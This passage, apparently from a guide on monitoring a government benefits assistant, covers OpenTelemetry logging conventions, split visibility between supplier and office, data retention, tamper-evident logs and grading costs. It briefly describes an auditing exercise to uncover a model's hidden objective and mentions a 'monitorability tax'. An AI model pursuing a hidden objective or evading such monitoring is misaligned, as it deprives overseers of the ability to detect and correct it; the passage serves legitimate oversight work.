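The website, the document search and the model may come from different suppliers, and their records are easier to combine in a shared format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes one, with "semantic conventions" that give each kind of information an agreed name. For a call to a model, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* always requires only the kind of operation and the provider's name. It also requires an error type if the call failed and the requested model's name if available, and it recommends token counts.

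Software that follows the conventions doesn't record questions, answers or the model's instructions by default. OpenTelemetry's reasons are storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately. Developers can put the text in the spans, which suits systems still in testing, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. The project recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive or bulky data. The default protects privacy, but an office that installed tracing and never changed the default could not test its 2% ceiling.

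OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also defines a standard way to record grades. Each grade includes the name of a metric and can include a score, a label and an explanation. Each team decides what these mean. The project notes that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

The table compares the conventions with what the office needs. It also draws on OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a full list of the fields for generative AI.

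| Information | What has a standard field | What the office must settle itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model requested and the model that answered | How to learn of changes that leave the name the same |
| Instructions | The prompt's name; its text, if switched on | A version number |
| Retrieved documents | An identifier and a relevance score, if switched on | Which version of the document the assistant used |
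| Tool actions | The tool's name; its inputs and results, if switched on | Whether the action was permitted and correct |
| Grade | Metric, score, label, explanation | The rubric, and who or what did the grading |
| User group and later outcome | Nothing in the list for generative AI | Both fields |

The row on documents would matter most for the outdated income limit. If the document keeps the same identifier after somebody corrects it, the standard fields will look the same for right and wrong answers, so the office would have to add a version number or keep a copy of the passage.

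Recording both the model name in the request and the one in the response can reveal a change of version. For example, a request for "gpt-4" might be answered by "gpt-4-0613". But a fault in how a provider runs a model, such as the one that corrupted some of Claude's output in 2025, may not change the name. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider may not be the real one, because the same client software can work with several companies' models.

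The conventions are still changing. Their status was "Development" in spring 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that they have since moved to their own repository. The project has renamed some fields and removed others, including an old field for the prompt that has no replacement. A dashboard that searches for an old name could show zero after an upgrade, which staff might mistake for a sign that nothing is wrong. To limit this risk, the project asks existing software to keep using the older names unless users opt in to the new ones.

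Adopting the conventions also takes work. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that OpenTelemetry's engineers have to find suitable places in each software framework to attach the recording code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. They are testing whether AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. A program called Weaver checks the telemetry against the conventions. It can confirm that a record has a document identifier, but not that the assistant used that document.

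### Fragmented logs and unvetted tools

Participants in NIST's workshops described problems that a shared format only partly solves. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as the main barrier to operational monitoring. When a system runs on many machines, each part may keep its own log, and somebody has to combine them. With several agents, communication delays make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant. If two clocks differ by a few seconds, the combined log may show an agent acting before it received its instructions.

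Another barrier is that different uses need different metrics. One participant said that teams calculate their metrics so differently that it "prevents us from building easy platform capabilities for monitoring". A general tool can store the grades of the benefits assistant's answers, but it can't define "materially wrong".

The office could buy a tool, since the market is growing quickly. But participants didn't know where to find vetted tools, and one asked, "Has anyone assessed them?" Rao and colleagues didn't assess any. The office could run a small trial by putting 50 answers it knows are wrong through the whole process, marked so they don't count in the results. If only 40 reach the graders with the right document attached, the tool is losing or damaging a fifth of the records.

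### Who can see what

Even a complete record may be split among organisations that don't share it.

| Party | What it can often see | What it often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Questions, answers, changes to the model | Whether claimants applied, and what the agency decided |
| Deployer | Complaints, the agency's decisions, its own documents | Changes to the model, faults at other customers |
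| Outside auditor | Whatever the other two hand over | Both the conversations and the outcomes |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* concludes that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. It also compares the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered "downstream attribution", for example through watermarks that let others recognise a model's output, though companies may do more than they publish.

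Rao and colleagues cite research that similarly found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors this and tells them. Deployers also can't see all the AI use within their own organizations. For example, if a caseworker pastes a claim into a chatbot on a personal account, the office has no record of it.

Suppose the supplier of the benefits assistant sends a quarter of all questions to a new version of the model for a week. Caseworkers grade 1,600 answers and find 30 wrong, or 1.9%, which seems acceptable. If they knew which version gave each answer, they would see that the old version got 14 of 1,200 wrong (1.2%) and the new one got 16 of 400 wrong (4%). Only the supplier has the version records and only the office has the grades, so neither can calculate these rates alone, and an auditor who receives only the weekly total has no reason to ask for them.

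Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that an auditor's skill can't always make up for missing data.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight often needs at least three layers. In the first, people correct individual outputs in real time, as when a radiologist changes an AI-written report. In the second, developers look at results over days or weeks and may retrain the system. In the third, compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. People in one layer may need information or powers that only another layer has, and badly designed oversight can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.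 The framework comes from discussion among specialists in several fields, not from a trial, so it doesn't show how much the layers reduce harm.

### Contracts, personal data and deletion dates

An organisation may be unable to share records even if it wants to. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who warn that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. The researchers add that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. A provider that has promised not to read its customers' conversations can't look for wrong answers in them. A deployer that sends conversations to the provider gives up some control, and one workshop participant complained that they couldn't see what outside suppliers would do with the data.

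Data-protection rules also limit what the office may collect for itself. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* advises organisations to establish a lawful basis, such as consent or a legal duty, before they collect personal data for monitoring. They should state the purpose, collect only what that purpose strictly requires, and set deletion dates.

If retention periods are short, a supplier may delete a record before the evidence is complete. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, the text of the 3 April answer disappears on 3 May, almost four weeks before the agency refuses the claim, and the supplier can no longer investigate. Anthropic could identify its January 2026 incident in August only because the transcript still existed.

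The office can address much of this in the contract, which could require the supplier to attach a version number to every answer, announce changes in advance, and keep the technical record for at least ten weeks. The office should also get the supplier to agree to auditor access before signing, because a supplier has little reason to agree after an incident.

### Sharing totals and reviewing records on site

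The organisations can recover some of the missing information without exchanging conversations. In the example of the two model versions, the supplier could send the office a list of answer identifiers with version numbers. The office would match these to its grades and send back the number of graded answers and the number of errors for each version. Both would learn that the new version was worse, without the supplier seeing any claimants' questions.

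Totals can still reveal something about individuals. Suppose the office reports that the assistant told 11 people in a village that they didn't qualify. A man then has his record deleted, and the revised total is 10. Anyone who knows about the deletion can now work out that the assistant told him he didn't qualify.

Organizations often suppress small counts as a precaution, but this can hide a serious fault. If the office withholds every count below ten, it won't report six errors among 50 Polish answers, a 12% error rate. It could wait until it has several weeks of Polish answers, but it would then detect faults later.

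Totals also don't show why an answer was wrong. To find out why, the supplier could send an analysis program to run on the office's own computers, or the office's caseworkers could read the answers and pass on a description without personal details. An auditor could visit the office and grade a sample of answers there.

The auditor would have to choose the sample, because an office that wants a good result could pick its best answers. The office might also alter records before the visit. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends recording who has looked at the logs and storing them so that unauthorised changes are detectable. For example, the office could give the auditor a short code that a program calculates from each day's log. If anybody later changes a word in the log, recalculating the code will give a result that doesn't match the auditor's copy.

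A fingerprint can't show that the log was complete in the first place, but ordinary telemetry can help reveal gaps. If the server counted 100,000 requests and the log contains 97,000 answers, the auditor should ask about the other 3,000.

### Privacy against detection

The argument for keeping more is that nobody knows beforehand which details will explain a failure. Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's diagnosis of its 2025 bugs, for instance. And if the office has deleted the names of the people who asked about income in April, it can't tell them that the answer was wrong.

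The argument for keeping less data is that people may tell a benefits assistant about an illness, a debt or a violent partner, and a leak could do them more harm than a wrong answer. If claimants fear that others will read their questions, they may also leave out facts that the assistant needs. Removing names offers limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could identify its user, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites studies in which researchers recovered sensitive information from data meant to be anonymous.

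*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats the balance as unsolved in general, but the office can make progress by looking at one condition at a time. To test the 2% ceiling in one language, it needs the text of about 800 randomly chosen answers a week. If it keeps each text for ten weeks, to allow time for the agency's decisions to arrive, it holds about 8,000 at any time. Keeping every answer for that long would mean holding seven million, which testing the ceiling doesn't justify.

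To find misinformed claimants, the office needs to record something about every answer, but not the whole conversation. It could keep the date, the topic, whether the assistant said yes or no, the version of the document it used, and a code in place of the claimant's name. The list matching codes to names would be kept in a separate, more restricted file. After discovering the outdated limit, staff could search for everyone who received a yes based on the old document. They would also contact some people who had received correct answers, because the record doesn't include incomes. Staff could not reach anonymous website users who hadn't left an address for corrections.

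Misuse is harder, because investigators may need long, linked histories of conversations. The office might also be tempted to search its monitoring records for claimants who seem to have understated their income. This would conflict with the guidance in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, which would limit the use of monitoring data to detecting and documenting incidents. It could also discourage honest people from asking questions. If the office wants to look for fraud in conversations, it should justify that separately and tell claimants before they type anything.

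### What monitoring costs

The prices in this table are invented, but they show how the costs compare.

| Task | Price per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A judge grades all 100,000 of a day's answers | 1 cent | $1,000 |
| A judge grades a random 10,000 | 1 cent | $100 |
| Caseworkers grade a random 1,000 | $2 | $2,000 |

Judging every answer is poor value if the office wants only an error rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 human grades, a judge's 50,000 verdicts were worth about 600 more human grades. At these prices, the verdicts cost $500 and the extra grades would have cost $1,200. But most of that value comes from the first 10,000 verdicts, which are worth about 540 grades by the same formula. The other 40,000 cost $400 and are worth about 70 more, which caseworkers could have done for $140.

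Judging every answer makes more sense for finding individual mistakes. If 3.9% of answers are wrong and the judge has the error rates assumed earlier, it flags about 6,000 of the day's answers, of which about 3,100 are wrong. It costs $12,000 for caseworkers to read all the flagged answers. Including the $1,000 for the judge, the total is about $4 per wrong answer found, compared with about $51 if caseworkers read answers at random.

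Small services pay much more for each answer they give, because the sample they need hardly depends on their total number of answers. Grading 800 answers a week costs $1,600. That is 0.2 cents per answer for the benefits assistant, which gives 700,000 answers a week, and 23 cents for a council chatbot that gives 7,000. Each additional language that the office tests separately adds $1,600 a week.

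Storage is cheap by comparison if the records are short. At 10 kilobytes each, a day's 100,000 records take up one gigabyte. At a made-up price of 10 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a year's records would cost about $37 a month. The risk to claimants is therefore a much better reason to delete records than the cost of storing them. An agent that reads long documents at every step could produce records hundreds of times larger.

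Monitoring involves more than the cost of computing. Rao and colleagues mention hidden human labour, the difficulty of hiring qualified staff and a possible "monitorability tax", under which developers might have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep an agent's behaviour open to monitoring. One participant also pointed out that building monitoring into a product depends on customers' support. Wrong answers harm claimants, who aren't the supplier's customers, so the office has to ask for monitoring on their behalf. It will get the best terms if it includes monitoring in the tender, while suppliers are still competing for the contract.
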